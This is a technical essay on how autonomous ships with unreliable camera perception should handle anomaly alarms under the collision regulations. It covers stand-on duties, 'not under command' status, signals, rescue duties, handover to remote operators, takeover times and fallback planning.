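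Under Rule 7, a ship that has any doubt about a risk of collision must assume that the risk exists, and it must not make assumptions from "scanty information". Not every warning raises such doubt. If radar has tracked a ship for ten minutes on a steadily changing compass bearing, a strange camera image on the other side provides little information about that ship. But if there is an unexplained contact near the track, the autonomous ship should act cautiously. AIS is a weak substitute for the camera. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency accepts that AIS may help to identify ships early but says it should not be the basis for deciding whether a risk exists.

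The diver flag shows why a ship needs to know what kind of vessel it has met. Under Rule 27, a diving vessel too small to carry the usual shapes must show a rigid copy of the alpha flag at least 1 metre high. The vessel counts as "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre", so Rule 18 requires power-driven vessels to keep out of its way. If a detector reports only "small boat", the ship does not learn that divers are present or that it has this duty. A flag on a buoy does not create the duty, because a buoy is not a vessel. A ship must still keep clear of the buoy under Rule 2, which requires it to follow the ordinary practice of seamen, and local rules may impose further duties.

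### Making the response visible

Rule 8 requires action to avoid a collision to be positive, early, and large enough to be noticed from another ship by eye or on radar. It also warns against a series of small changes, which is hard to reconcile with a response that strengthens as evidence builds up. A ship that slows from 12 knots to 10, then to 8, and then turns by 10 degrees may be responding sensibly to an unknown object, but it looks indecisive from another ship. Once another vessel is close enough to be affected, the ship should combine these steps into one clear change where it can.

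As the Maritime and Coastguard Agency points out, other ships notice a substantial turn more readily than a change of speed. One minute after cutting its thrust, the coasting cargo ship is only about 30 to 50 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, and after two minutes about 110 to 160 metres. An officer watching from a mile or two away could easily miss the change at first.

In a narrow channel, Rule 9 requires a ship to keep to the starboard side as far as is safe and practicable, and to avoid anchoring if circumstances allow. A vessel under 20 metres long must not impede a ship that can navigate safely only within the channel. If the ferry's monitor fires in the middle of a fairway, holding position may break Rule 9, so the ferry should normally clear the fairway before it stops. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that a planner that follows the crossing rule but ignores Rule 9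 can cause problems, because the small ferry may have to make way for a larger ship that would normally give way to it.

A traffic separation scheme divides ships into one-way lanes. Rule 10 requires a ship to follow the direction of its lane, so the cargo ship cannot turn round. It may enter the zone between the lanes in an emergency "to avoid immediate danger", and it may use the inshore traffic zone for the same reason. An alarm that does not locate a hazard hardly meets that test. A waiting area should therefore be somewhere the ship can reach by leaving the lane in the normal way, either at its end or from the side at a small angle.

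### Poor camera perception in clear weather

Rule 19 covers ships in fog, and much of it would suit a ship with unreliable cameras. It calls for a speed adapted to the conditions and engines ready for immediate use. If a ship cannot avoid a close encounter with another vessel ahead, it must slow to the minimum speed at which it can keep its course. The rule doesn't assign one ship to give way and the other to stand on, so both have to act.

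However, the cargo ship cannot choose to follow Rule 19 instead of the normal rules on a clear day. The definition of restricted visibility covers fog, mist, snow, heavy rain, sandstorms and "any other similar causes". The named conditions all affect the air between ships, and software that fails to interpret a clear image is not much like any of them. COLREG also treats vessels as in sight of one another when one can be observed visually from the other. The other crew can see the cargo ship, so the ordinary crossing rules apply and the other officer will expect the cargo ship to follow them.

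The Maritime and Coastguard Agency recognises that a remotely operated vessel might apply Rule 19 because of a local restriction that does not affect every ship nearby. If the cargo ship manoeuvres as though it were in fog while the other ship expects it to hold its course, each ship's actions may undo the other's. The cargo ship can take the precautions in Rule 19, such as slowing down and keeping its engines ready, but only where they do not conflict with its duties to ships that can see it.

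### Slowing to assess or keeping course and speed

When two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, Rule 15 requires the vessel with the other on its starboard side to give way. Under Rule 16, this give-way vessel must take early and substantial action. The other vessel, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed under Rule 17 so that the give-way vessel can plan around it.

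The stand-on ship may act alone as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action. The stand-on ship must act once the give-way ship can no longer prevent the collision by itself. If the stand-on ship acts alone in a crossing, it should avoid turning to port for a ship on its own port side.

Rule 8(e) requires a vessel to slow or stop if necessary to avoid collision or "allow more time to assess the situation". On its face, this describes what a ship needs to do when its anomaly alarm goes off. The rule applies in any visibility and to any vessel, including a stand-on ship.

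Rule 8 requires that action to avoid collision follow the other steering rules, including Rule 17. Together, the two rules seem to allow a stand-on ship to slow once one of the conditions in Rule 17 applies, but not merely because its software is uncertain. Before there is a risk of collision, a ship has no duty to keep its course and speed, so it is free to slow. COLREG does not specify a distance at which that duty begins.

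Rule 2(b) also allows a ship to depart from the rules when special circumstances, including a ship's limitations, make this necessary "to avoid immediate danger". In a law journal article on Rule 17, Bozzi writes that a stand-on ship may abandon its duty only when this is a necessary and proportionate response to an immediate risk of collision, and that courts judge such departures cautiously, case by case. An unidentified object directly ahead could qualify if the ship is about to run out of room, but a high anomaly score alone probably could not.

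This exception is hard to write into software. *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping*, an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes automating departures from a set of rules without a human as an inherent challenge. It also mentions research projects said to show that autonomous vessels can meet or exceed the present collision-avoidance rules. Success in ordinary encounters would not show that a vessel can judge when to break a rule, which is harder. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, doubts whether any function can be completely autonomous in practice when the Code also requires human oversight. That oversight is valuable for a departure under Rule 2, but only if the person has time to use it.

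### A crossing with six minutes to run

Suppose the cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots in clear weather. Another cargo ship of about the same size is heading east at 12 knots and approaches from its port side. The ships are 1.7 nautical miles apart, and each is 1.2 nautical miles from the point where their courses cross. Both will reach that point in six minutes if neither changes course or speed. The eastbound ship has the other on its starboard side, so it must give way.

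At this moment the northbound ship's monitor raises an alarm, and its radar shows an unexplained object 1,500 metres ahead. The table compares four responses that begin immediately. The passing distances are simple calculations between the ships' centres. In the second column the eastbound ship does nothing. In the third it turns 20 degrees to starboard as the alarm sounds, intending to pass behind the northbound ship.

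| Northbound ship's response | Passing distance if the other ship does nothing | Passing distance if it turns 20° to starboard | What the other officer would probably infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | Collision | 550 m | The ship is standing on as expected |
| Coast down to 6 knots, then hold that speed | 660–790 m | 0–100 m | Little at first, then perhaps an invitation to pass ahead |
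| Turn 90° to starboard | More than 1,600 m | 1,600–2,100 m | The ship has decided to avoid the encounter itself |
| Crash stop at the IMO limit | 650 m | 140 m | An emergency or an engine fault |

Slowing works well if the other ship does nothing, but it can be dangerous if that ship has already given way. The eastbound officer steers to pass behind a cargo ship moving at 12 knots, and if the cargo ship slows, it will still be in the water the officer planned to pass through. A larger turn of 30 degrees would leave more room, but slowing would still cut the passing distance from about 810 metres to between 380 and 470. A careful officer would notice the problem and turn further, because Rule 8 requires the officer to check that the turn is working, but the cargo ship would still have created a danger that did not exist before the alarm.

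Stopping has the same weakness, and the result depends on how quickly the ship stops. The crash stop in the table takes almost ten minutes, so the ship is still moving when the other ship passes. If it stopped much faster, the other ship would cross ahead of it instead. In both cases, the officer on the eastbound ship cannot tell where the stopping ship will come to rest or whether it will start moving again.

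The turn to starboard gives the largest margins and takes the ship away from the unknown object. It follows Rule 17's advice against turning to port, and the changed angle of the hull is easy to see. The calculation assumes that the ship soon regains the speed it loses in the turn. It also assumes safe water and no third ship to starboard, which the cargo ship has to confirm from its chart and radar.

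The ship should nevertheless hold its course and speed at first. At the IMO turning limit, it has 156 seconds before it must turn to avoid the object. It can use the first two minutes to check the alarm, alert the ROC and see whether the eastbound ship responds. If the eastbound ship has done nothing after 156 seconds, it is about 1,780 metres away, with less than three and a half minutes to the crossing point. By then it should be apparent that the eastbound ship is not giving way, so Rule 17 permits the turn needed to avoid the object.

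The conflict is harder to resolve when the object is closer. If it is only 700 metres away, the ship has to begin its turn within 26 seconds, when the other ship is still 2.9 kilometres away and may be about to give way. Rule 17 alone would not yet justify the turn. The justification would depend on Rule 2 and on good evidence that the object is dangerous.

The problem largely disappears if the eastbound ship carries the monitor, because that ship has to give way anyway. An early turn to starboard is then both a good response to doubt and the expected manoeuvre under the rules. Slowing early also works because it lets the northbound ship pass ahead.

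A ship with unreliable cameras may not know whether it must give way or stand on. Rule 15 applies only when both vessels are power-driven. If the radar contact to port is a sailing boat, a vessel engaged in fishing or a diving boat, the cargo ship normally has to give way to it under Rule 18. Enevoldsen and colleagues call misclassifying a vessel a major risk, because people on other vessels expect everyone they meet to follow COLREG. A ship that has lost confidence in its cameras should therefore slow or turn well before a contact becomes a collision risk, when it does not yet need to know whether it is the stand-on ship.

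### May the ship declare itself "not under command"?

A ship would avoid many of these problems if other vessels had to keep clear of it, and COLREG provides for this when a vessel is "not under command". Rule 3(f) defines such a vessel as one that "through some exceptional circumstance" cannot manoeuvre as the rules require, and therefore cannot keep out of another vessel's way. It shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. Power-driven, sailing and fishing vessels in sight of it must then keep clear.

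There is a reasonable argument for letting a ship with unreliable perception use the "not under command" status. The definition does not mention engines or rudders. To manoeuvre "as required by these Rules", a ship has to know where other vessels are, what they are and which way they are going. Without that knowledge, it cannot keep out of their way, even with a working rudder. Showing two red lights would at least warn other crews not to rely on it to do so. If it showed normal lights, they could expect manoeuvres it may not be able to make.

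The argument against treating the ship as not under command is stronger for an ordinary camera alarm, because the ship can still turn and slow, and its radar still shows most vessels. Fog also takes away much of a crew's view, yet Rule 19 requires lower speed and careful use of radar and does not treat every ship in fog as not under command. An alarm that recurs often is also hardly exceptional. If owners could claim priority whenever their software became uncertain, other crews would have to compensate for its weaknesses, and the autonomous ship would gain the privilege that the Code denies it.

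Past court decisions also favour a narrow reading. In 1969, a ship showing the two red lights collided with the *Ziemia Szczecinska* in the Strait of Dover. The justification given for the lights was that bad weather prevented the ship from altering course. Britain's Court of Appeal rejected this in 1976 because the ship had been making more than 6 knots with full use of its engines and steering. Its owners had to pay three fifths of the damages. Courts have accepted circumstances such as engine or steering breakdown, a lost propeller or rudder, an anchor that does not hold, and exceptional weather.

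Several complaints concern ships that drift by choice. The Nautical Institute's *Displaying NUC Lights* describes a master who showed not-under-command (NUC) lights because his stopped engines were not immediately available. The person reporting this objected that stopping by choice is not an exceptional circumstance. A report to CHIRP, a confidential safety reporting programme, describes drifting ships answering radio calls with "You move, I'm not under command". The UK's Marine Guidance Note 152 states that a ship keeps its normal duties if it has shut down its engines for reasons other than breakdown or necessary maintenance.

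None of these cases involves a ship that can steer but cannot interpret its surroundings, so they do not fully settle the question. The claim becomes much more plausible if radar, lidar and AIS are also unreliable and nobody ashore can take over. Such a ship may be unable to avoid others, and showing the signals while it stops would be defensible. The claim should end as soon as an operator has a usable picture of the surroundings and control of the ship.

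Designers should not make a ship unable to keep clear of other vessels. A fallback program that holds a ferry in place and ignores traffic until someone resets it would create that inability by design. The ferry would not qualify as "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre", since that status depends on the nature of a vessel's work, such as dredging, laying cables or supporting divers.

### Stopped but still under way

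Under Rule 3(i), a vessel is under way whenever it is not at anchor, made fast to the shore or aground. A drifting cargo ship and a ferry holding position with its thrusters are therefore both under way, and both keep their duties as power-driven vessels. COLREG covers this situation with a fog signal for a vessel that is under way but stopped.

Under the UK guidance, a stopped ship that is not disabled must take avoiding action as usual, so a drifting ship may have to start its engine and give way to a vessel approaching from starboard. Some mariners argue that the crossing rule makes sense only when both ships are moving, and that other vessels should go round a stopped ship. Going round is good seamanship, but a stopped ship cannot count on other vessels to do it.

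This makes engine readiness part of the fallback state. If the cargo ship needs five minutes to restart and regain steering, another ship at 12 knots covers a nautical mile in that time, so the software has to track traffic well beyond that distance and begin the restart early. The ferry can move almost at once, which is another advantage of station-keeping over drifting.

An anchored ship is not under way and does not have the same duty to give way. Anchoring therefore helps in traffic if the ship anchors away from channels and traffic lanes and shows the correct signals. It still needs to watch for ships that have not detected it.

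### Telling other ships

COLREG has no light or sound signal to indicate that a ship cannot interpret the scene around it. The ship has to show its actual status and signal its actual movements. The table lists the main signals for the cargo ship.

| Situation | Lights, or shapes by day | Sound signals | AIS status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing or turning, with control | Normal running lights | With another vessel in sight: one short blast for a turn to starboard, two for port, three for astern propulsion | Under way using engine |
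| Drifting with the engine ready | Normal running lights | In restricted visibility: two prolonged blasts at least every two minutes | Under way using engine |
| At anchor | Anchor lights, or one ball | In restricted visibility: bell and gong at least every minute | At anchor |
| Unable to manoeuvre because of an exceptional circumstance | Two red lights, or two balls | In restricted visibility: one prolonged and two short blasts at least every two minutes | Not under command |

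"Under way using engine" matches the lights a drifting ship should show, although it may look wrong, and the engine should be ready for use. The anomaly alarm alone does not change any of these entries.

Under Rule 34(d), a ship sounds at least five short, rapid blasts when it does not understand another ship's intentions or doubts that the other is doing enough to avoid a collision. In the crossing example, the northbound ship should sound this signal if the eastbound ship keeps coming without giving way. The signal is not meant for doubt about a floating object. It may also not carry far enough at first, because COLREG's nominal whistle range for a ship of this length is 1.5 nautical miles and the ships are 1.7 nautical miles apart when the alarm sounds. Rule 36 allows other light or sound signals to attract attention if they cannot be mistaken for an authorised signal, but ships should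 avoid strobe lights.

VHF radio can convey more than a whistle, which is especially useful where crewed and autonomous ships mix. *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency* (Song, 2025) lists avoiding collisions without direct communication among the challenges of such traffic. A useful message gives the ship's name and position, then what the ship is doing: "Keeping course north at 12 knots, unidentified object ahead, may turn to starboard." This is better than "autonomous system degraded", which leaves the listener to guess what will happen. The ship should never use the radio to demand that others move when it has the duty to give way.

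A call takes time and may reach the wrong ship, and Rule 17 still applies if it goes unanswered. Øie and colleagues write that communication alone will not prevent a collision but can keep ships out of situations that need difficult manoeuvres. They recommend defining minimum risk conditions for failed communication too. According to MarineLink, power-driven vessels of 20 metres or more in US waters must carry a radiotelephone and state their intentions on it when necessary, and US courts have faulted ships for failing to signal properly or to answer calls.

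Vessel traffic services (VTS), the shore stations that monitor traffic in busy waters, can warn several ships at once, which is especially useful when the autonomous ship has entered a waiting area or stopped near a fairway. Under the IMO Code, a remote operations centre should have reliable means of communicating with third parties, including VTS. Staff ashore have to know before an alarm who will make the calls.

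### When the unknown object is a person in distress

If the unfamiliar object is someone who needs help, a response designed only to avoid danger can steer the ship away from them. A person in the water, an overturned boat or a crew waving from a life raft could all trigger the monitor. COLREG's distress signals include flames on a vessel, orange smoke, and arms slowly raised and lowered, and a system that does not recognise these signals may treat them as hazards to avoid.

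The duty to help comes mainly from SOLAS and the law of the sea. Under SOLAS, a master who can assist and receives information "from any source" that people are in distress at sea must go to their help with all speed. IMO applies this duty to autonomous ships through the master, who may be ashore. Under the Code, the ship and its ROC should have a ship-specific plan for providing assistance. People should be able to use the rescue equipment safely without a crew on board, and anyone the ship picks up should have a safe place to stay and a way to talk to the ROC.

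An anomaly score measures only how unusual a scene is, so it probably does not count as information that people are in distress. A model's description of "a person waving beside a capsized boat" comes much closer, even though the model might be mistaken. It would be hard to defend a system that produced such a description, steered away and resumed its voyage before anyone had read it.

The cargo ship should still turn to avoid running someone over, but it should not leave afterwards. At 12 knots, it moves 370 metres farther away every minute, and radar may never have detected the person. If a human might be involved, the ship should pass clear, slow down, record the position and stay close enough to keep watching until someone ashore has looked at the images. It should send ashore its clearest images, including the one that triggered the alarm, because the current view may no longer show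 the object.

If the person ashore confirms an emergency or cannot rule one out, the ROC should alert the coastguard at once. An uncrewed cargo ship may be unable to lift anyone from the water, but it can report the position, keep the casualty in view, light the area and shelter a small boat from the waves. The ferry can come closer, although it must keep its thrusters away from the casualty. Both ships still have to follow COLREG while they help, and stopping beside a casualty does not by itself make either a vessel not under command.

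## Handing over to a remote operations centre

A person ashore may immediately recognise a diver flag that the ferry's software cannot classify, so calling the ROC is an obvious response to an anomaly alarm. But the call makes the ship safer only after an operator has noticed it, worked out what is happening, taken control and got the ship to respond. Until then, the ship is moving or holding position near something its software has not identified.

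### From the alert to the first manoeuvre

A handover has six steps, and IMO sets out expectations for most of them in the MASS Code:

1. The ship alerts the ROC. The alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences of the situation and choose an action. Its sound should direct the operator to the workstation that handles the problem, and the master should receive alerts at all times.
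2. The operator acknowledges the alert. This shows only that someone has noticed it.
3. The operator works out what the scene means, what other vessels are doing and how the ship's own software is responding. Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do this and assume responsibility.
4. Control passes to the operator. The override should be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and immediate. Two locations should never have control at once, and displays in the ROC and on board should show which one has it. The ship should not be without control at any point during the change.
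5. The operator gives the first command, such as a new heading.
6. The operator confirms that the ship is carrying out the command. On the cargo ship this takes two checks, one that the command has arrived and another, some seconds later, that the bow is swinging.

An operator should have an "immediate" override available, but also "ample time" to understand the scene before using it. Someone who takes the joystick before understanding the scene could steer the ferry over the divers. If the operator's controls start from neutral, taking over while the cargo ship is halfway through an avoiding turn could centre its rudder and interrupt the turn. The controls should therefore start from the ship's current rudder and thrust settings.

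A remote operator can direct a ship without steering it by hand. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, doubts that people who have long since lost their ship-handling skills could control a ship entirely by hand. He suggests that they set a heading and speed, drag a waypoint on the chart, or click on one of several alternatives that the software has drawn, with manual control as a last resort. This suits the cargo ship well, because a person can approve a turn to a waiting area much faster than they can get used to how the ship handles. Choosing from the software's alternatives works only if at least one of them is good. On the ferry, which responds quickly and can stop at any time, a joystick is a more reasonable choice.

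### How long a takeover takes

Published takeover times range from about 20 seconds to several minutes, largely because the studies measured different things.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed numbers, from a simulator experiment. Sixteen licensed navigators and 16 regular video game players supervised a virtual version of milliAmpere2, the ferry from the Trondheim trial. The ferry stopped to let one boat pass, as intended, but this left it in the path of a second boat moving at about 5 knots. If the participant did not take control, the second boat hit the ferry. Participants had either 20 or 60 seconds from the start of the hazard to the collision, and the system warned them in only some runs.

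| Takeovers in time | One ferry, lighter traffic | Three ferries, heavier traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, with a warning | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds, no warning | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds, with or without a warning | 100% | 100% |

All participants took control in time when they had a minute, but with 20 seconds, success depended on the warning and the workload. Those who had three ferries and no warning never took control in time. The exact percentages deserve little weight because each comes from few runs. The three-ferry condition also had 15 boats in the canal instead of fewer than ten, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the extra ferries.

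Every participant given a minute took control, but often without a comfortable margin, even though the small ferry can stop within a few metres. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if the ferry was still farther from both boats than the combined length of two vessels, about 15 metres. According to their statistical model, the chance of an adequate takeover was 69 per cent with 60 seconds available and 20 per cent with 20 seconds. In three sessions, the collision happened after the participant had taken control.

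*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) appears to report the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Veitch and colleagues found that performance fell when people supervised three vessels, had little time or lacked decision support. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall. The length of the monitoring period affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. However, the longer period was 30 minutes, and a real watch can last for hours.

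Christensen and colleagues cite a similar lower figure from an experiment on highly automated inland vessels. Shyshova and others reported in 2024 that takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios.

The longer times are estimates from memory, not measurements. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. They estimated that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide, compared with 6.1 minutes for a routine call. For emergencies, nine of the 47 estimated five minutes, and the longest estimate was ten. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

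These estimates include the walk to the bridge, which an operator in the ROC does not have to make. But a captain arriving on the bridge has a colleague there who has been watching the situation. Porathe thinks an officer who has been following events may need only seconds, while an operator who has been busy with another ship will more likely need minutes. That fits the experiments and the survey, although neither tested it directly.

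The difference matters for the cargo ship that has an unknown object 1,500 metres ahead and may have to begin its turn within 156 seconds. An operator who is already watching could probably take control before then, but someone who needs the survey's average of 174 seconds would be too late. The maximum response time $T_{\mathrm{MR}}$ has to cover the slowest takeovers rather than the average, so a ship's designers should measure those in their own ROC.

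None of these studies timed people interpreting an unknown scene. In the ferry experiment, the danger was an ordinary boat on a visible course. A mariner might recognise a diver flag faster, but an object that nobody can identify could take much longer to interpret.

### Why the operator may see no more than the ship

The operator gets information mostly from the ship's own sensors. Øie and colleagues point out that a person can help with detection only if the ROC receives something a person can interpret and the software cannot. They describe a ship that picks up a weak radar echo in high seas and then loses it. The operator must search a large area of rough water through a camera, with little chance of finding the object. Classifying an object is easier because its position is known, but the operator may still have to rely on the camera alone to tell a fishing buoy from a person in the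 water.

Remote operators also lack the physical cues available on board and so depend more on the technology, Lynch writes in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people monitored simulated unmanned cargo ships using a prototype built on a full ship's bridge system. The trials suggested that human-factor problems, including limits on what operators can perceive, can remain even when every technical component is reliable. Six participants are too few to show how common such problems would be.

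Operators also start without knowing what has just happened. Øie and colleagues compare them with a captain called to the bridge, who can ask the officer on watch what led up to the call. A remote operator has only the current display and perhaps a recording. The survey by Wróbel and colleagues suggests that losing the officer's account matters. Recalling their most stressful call, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and messages, and 11 called the alarms ineffective.

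The operator may be looking at another ship when the alert comes. Man and Persson describe work in remote centres for electric ro-ro ferries as a shift from direct control to supervision, possibly of several vessels at once. According to Porathe, the European research project MUNIN envisaged six ships per operator on the open ocean and probably one during mooring. In the arrangement Øie and colleagues studied, one bridge operator and one engine operator look after three ships but can control only one at a time. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

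Under IMO's provisions, workstations that show alerts for several ships should sort the alerts by ship and let staff delegate those for some ships to another workstation. In an emergency, dedicated operators should be able to stay in control of the affected ship until the emergency is over. A centre can meet these provisions only if a second person is free to take over the other ships.

### Alarm fatigue

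False alarms can use up an operator's time even when every ship is safe. At the earlier estimate of 18 an hour per ship under the three-in-a-row rule, an operator with three ships would get 54 an hour, or one every 67 seconds. If each took a minute to check, the operator would spend 54 minutes of every hour on false alarms.

People do not keep checking carefully at that rate. Øie and colleagues warn that operators can miss important events when there are too many alarms, and that alarm fatigue makes them less vigilant. They based their study on a two-day workshop with industry experts and an analysis of how a collision could happen, so they identified the risk but did not measure it.

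Porathe describes how the cruise ship *Viking Sky* registered 18 low-oil alarms in four hours on the morning of 23 March 2019. The engine control room acknowledged them, each one cleared within seconds, and the ship continued its voyage. That afternoon it lost all propulsion in a storm and drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding. The case suggests that repeated alarms should remain visible as a pattern after they clear. The same applies to alerts from an anomaly monitor that keeps reacting to something in one part of a harbour. Porathe was writing before the final accident report, however, and the case does not prove that the crew had stopped taking the alarms seriously.

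Alarm fatigue is a further reason to check warnings on board before calling anyone. An operator who gets two calls on a watch is far more likely to give each proper attention than one who gets 50 an hour.

### What a person can add

Remote operators are most useful when the sensors have captured the scene well but the software cannot interpret it. Examples include an improvised "keep out" sign, a man waving from a rowing boat who might be in trouble or just greeting the passengers, and the diver flag, if the camera image is sharp enough. Operators can also draw on context that is not in the image, such as a regatta planned for that afternoon or dredging that began the day before.

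Operators can also get new information. If they recognise the diver flag, they can call the diving boat or the harbour authorities and ask how many people are down and where, which no sensor on the ferry can tell them. If sun glare leaves a white patch in the camera image, the operator can't see through it any better than the software can, but can ask a nearby vessel what is there. Øie and colleagues recommend a routine for using the radio to check for other vessels when a ship's detection systems are degraded.

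Radio communication may be hard to automate. Christensen and colleagues cite a simulator study by Hodne and others (2024) in which people trusted an automated voice on VHF radio less than a human officer.

A handover is therefore a good response when the image is clear but its meaning is not. When the image is poor, an operator who cannot reach anyone by radio may have no more information than the ship's systems, so the ship should carry out its planned fallback response without waiting.

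### What the alert should show

Christensen and colleagues used their five live runs with the diver flag to study the handover. None of the five operators had experience of remote driving, and three had never driven a boat. The researchers asked them to imagine that they were captains in charge of several ferries. The operators knew that an anomaly would occur and that they would have to take control and bring the boat to the nearest dock, but they did not know that the anomaly would be a diver flag. They thought aloud during the run and answered questions afterwards.

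All five participants at least partly identified the anomaly, took over safely and reached the dock without a collision. They all considered the system more useful than no guidance. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy, partly because nobody had to notice the alert while doing other work. The researchers brought each person to the control station only after the model had chosen a path and the boat had begun to move. The study also did not measure takeover times.

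The complaints were more informative than the success rate. The system put the alert and the model's explanation on an upper screen and the map on a lower one. People who watched the camera view often missed details on the map, including where and when the system had first detected the anomaly, while those who relied on the map paid less attention to what was happening in the water. Several could not tell whether the software was steering the boat or only suggesting a path. They also found the explanation, which has about 50 words in the printed example, too long to read while they had to act.

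These comments, together with Porathe's sketch of an alert screen, suggest what to show first.

| Information | Example for the ferry | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control and what the vessel is doing | "Ferry in control, holding position" | Operators did not know whether the software was acting |
| What caused the alarm, marked in the camera image | "Unidentified flag on buoy, 40 m ahead" | Attention was split between the screens |
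| When it was first detected | "First seen 25 s ago" | Operators missed this on the map |
| The next automatic step and the time left | "Returning to quay in 50 s" | The operator needs to know how urgent the decision is |
| Available choices | "Return now", "Stay", "Take control" | Manual steering takes longer and needs practice |

If the choices were buttons, the message would have fewer than half as many words as the printed example. The longer explanation can remain available for anyone who wants it. Operators also asked for the camera view to show the vessel's predicted path and a recommended safe corridor, and for continuous tracking so that the object would not seem to disappear. A shorter message and these additions would probably help, but Christensen and colleagues have not tested them.

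An alert about an unknown scene should present any label as a guess and place it beside the image that triggered the alarm. Porathe acknowledges that a screen like his depends on the software interpreting the situation correctly, which will not always be possible. The models tested for Semantic Lookout often labelled diver flags as ordinary buoys, and a confident "buoy" label could lead an operator to make the same mistake. If the monitor cannot locate the object, the alert should give its position as unknown instead of outlining the most likely candidate.

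Ten seconds of video from before the alarm, with the tracks of nearby vessels, would also help, because it could replace some of what an officer on the bridge would have told the captain. The operator should be able to skip the video, since ten seconds is a large part of the time available on a small ferry.

### While the ship waits for an answer

A handover changes who makes the decisions but not the ship's speed, its position or the danger ahead, so it is not a minimal risk condition. If the cargo ship sends an alert and continues at 12 knots, it is no safer until somebody acts. Under the Code, a ship should be able to notify its operators when it enters a fallback state, so the notice accompanies the fallback response rather than replacing it. Porathe writes that automation should never "give up and hand the ship over to an unprepared operator".

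The ship therefore needs a safe action to take while it waits, and a timer that starts the next action. The ferry might first stop short of the buoy, then return to the quay.

The cargo ship's timer has to allow for the time an operator needs after answering. Suppose that the ship must turn within 156 seconds, that its designers want a margin of 26 seconds, and that an operator needs 60 seconds from acknowledging the alert to taking effective control. The ship would then start its own turn after 130 seconds, and an acknowledgement after more than 70 seconds would come too late for a full takeover. The sequence might look like this if nobody takes control:

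| Time after the alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The ship alerts the responsible operator and slows down if traffic allows |
| 20 s | If nobody has acknowledged the alert, a second alarm goes to a backup operator and the master |
| 70 s | The ship confirms by chart and radar that the water to starboard is clear, and the ROC display announces the coming turn |
| 130 s | The ship turns towards its waiting area and reports that it has done so |

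These times are illustrative, and slowing down would add to the margin. The second alarm has a precedent in the Code's provisions on fire. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, another should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. Øie and colleagues suggest ways to make an answer more likely, including a portable alarm for staff who leave the room, a motion sensor that detects an absent or sleeping operator, and an off-duty colleague on call nearby. They also recommend training the engine operator to supervise navigation when the bridge operator is away or busy.

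Acknowledging the alert should silence the sound without stopping the timer. Otherwise, an operator could acknowledge it, turn to a more urgent call and unintentionally cancel the ship's only remaining protection. The timer should stop only when the operator takes control or deliberately chooses one of the options. If the operator takes control and then gives no command, the remote operations centre should get another alarm, because the ship may still be heading towards the object. The software should not take control back, because doing so while the operator is quietly monitoring the situation would undermine the override.

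### If the link degrades or drops

The radio link may fail while the operator is trying to help. Øie and colleagues treat losing it as a realistic event for highly automated ships. IMO expects the ship and the ROC to monitor the quality of the connection against stated requirements and to respond if it degrades, entering a fallback state where necessary. A single fault should not reduce the link's capacity. If capacity falls, the most important data should have priority.

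A poor link can mislead an operator more than a lost one. If the video freezes, the operator may still see open water after a boat has entered it. Every image should therefore show when it was taken, with a clear warning when it is out of date. A delay of a second or two makes joystick control difficult, but the operator can still command a heading or a waypoint because the ship does the fine steering itself. The operator could switch to such commands before giving up control altogether.

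The most dangerous moment to lose the link is just after the operator has taken over, because the last command may have been right for only a few seconds. If the cargo ship has its rudder hard over when the connection drops, it should neither keep circling nor resume the voyage that led to the alarm. The software should take control after a short, fixed interval without a valid signal and begin the fallback response planned for those waters. The operator should know the interval and the response in advance, because once the link fails, the only way to find out what the ship is doing may be to ask other vessels or shore stations.

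When the connection returns, the remote operations centre first needs current information from the ship. The operator should then take control deliberately, as in any other transfer. Control should not return to the joystick automatically, because someone may have left it pushed to one side.

Losing the link can also disable software that helps the boat interpret what it sees. Both Semantic Lookout and the anomaly monitor that Christensen and colleagues adapted rely on models that run in the cloud. If the boat has no other internet connection, it simultaneously loses the operator, the monitor and the model that might have recognised the flag. The researchers suggest testing smaller models that could run on board. Until a ship carries one that works well enough, its response to a lost link should depend only on onboard equipment, such as radar, satellite positioning and the chart.

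## Writing the response plan, testing it and returning to normal operation

A ship without a crew can carry out only the responses its designers prepared. They have to set out in a written plan how the ship chooses between turning, slowing, stopping and calling for help, so that a national authority can approve the plan and inspectors can test it. The MASS Code describes what the cargo ship's plan should contain. The Code does not cover the ferry, but its operator could use the same structure.

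### What the plan has to contain

IMO treats a fallback state as one of several mitigation layers, which are measures that keep a dangerous situation from becoming an accident. These layers should be mostly independent, and there should be more of them when the risk is higher. Designers should plan for single failures and for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. For example, low sun can cause errors in the object detector and the anomaly monitor at the same time.

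The designers also have to assess the risk of each fallback state and show that it keeps the situation from getting worse. Depending on that assessment, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time in normal operation. The Code does not explain how to judge independence, and two states that look different can depend on the same information. For example, a waiting track and a retreat to open water can both fail if the ship chooses them using the same faulty picture of its surroundings.

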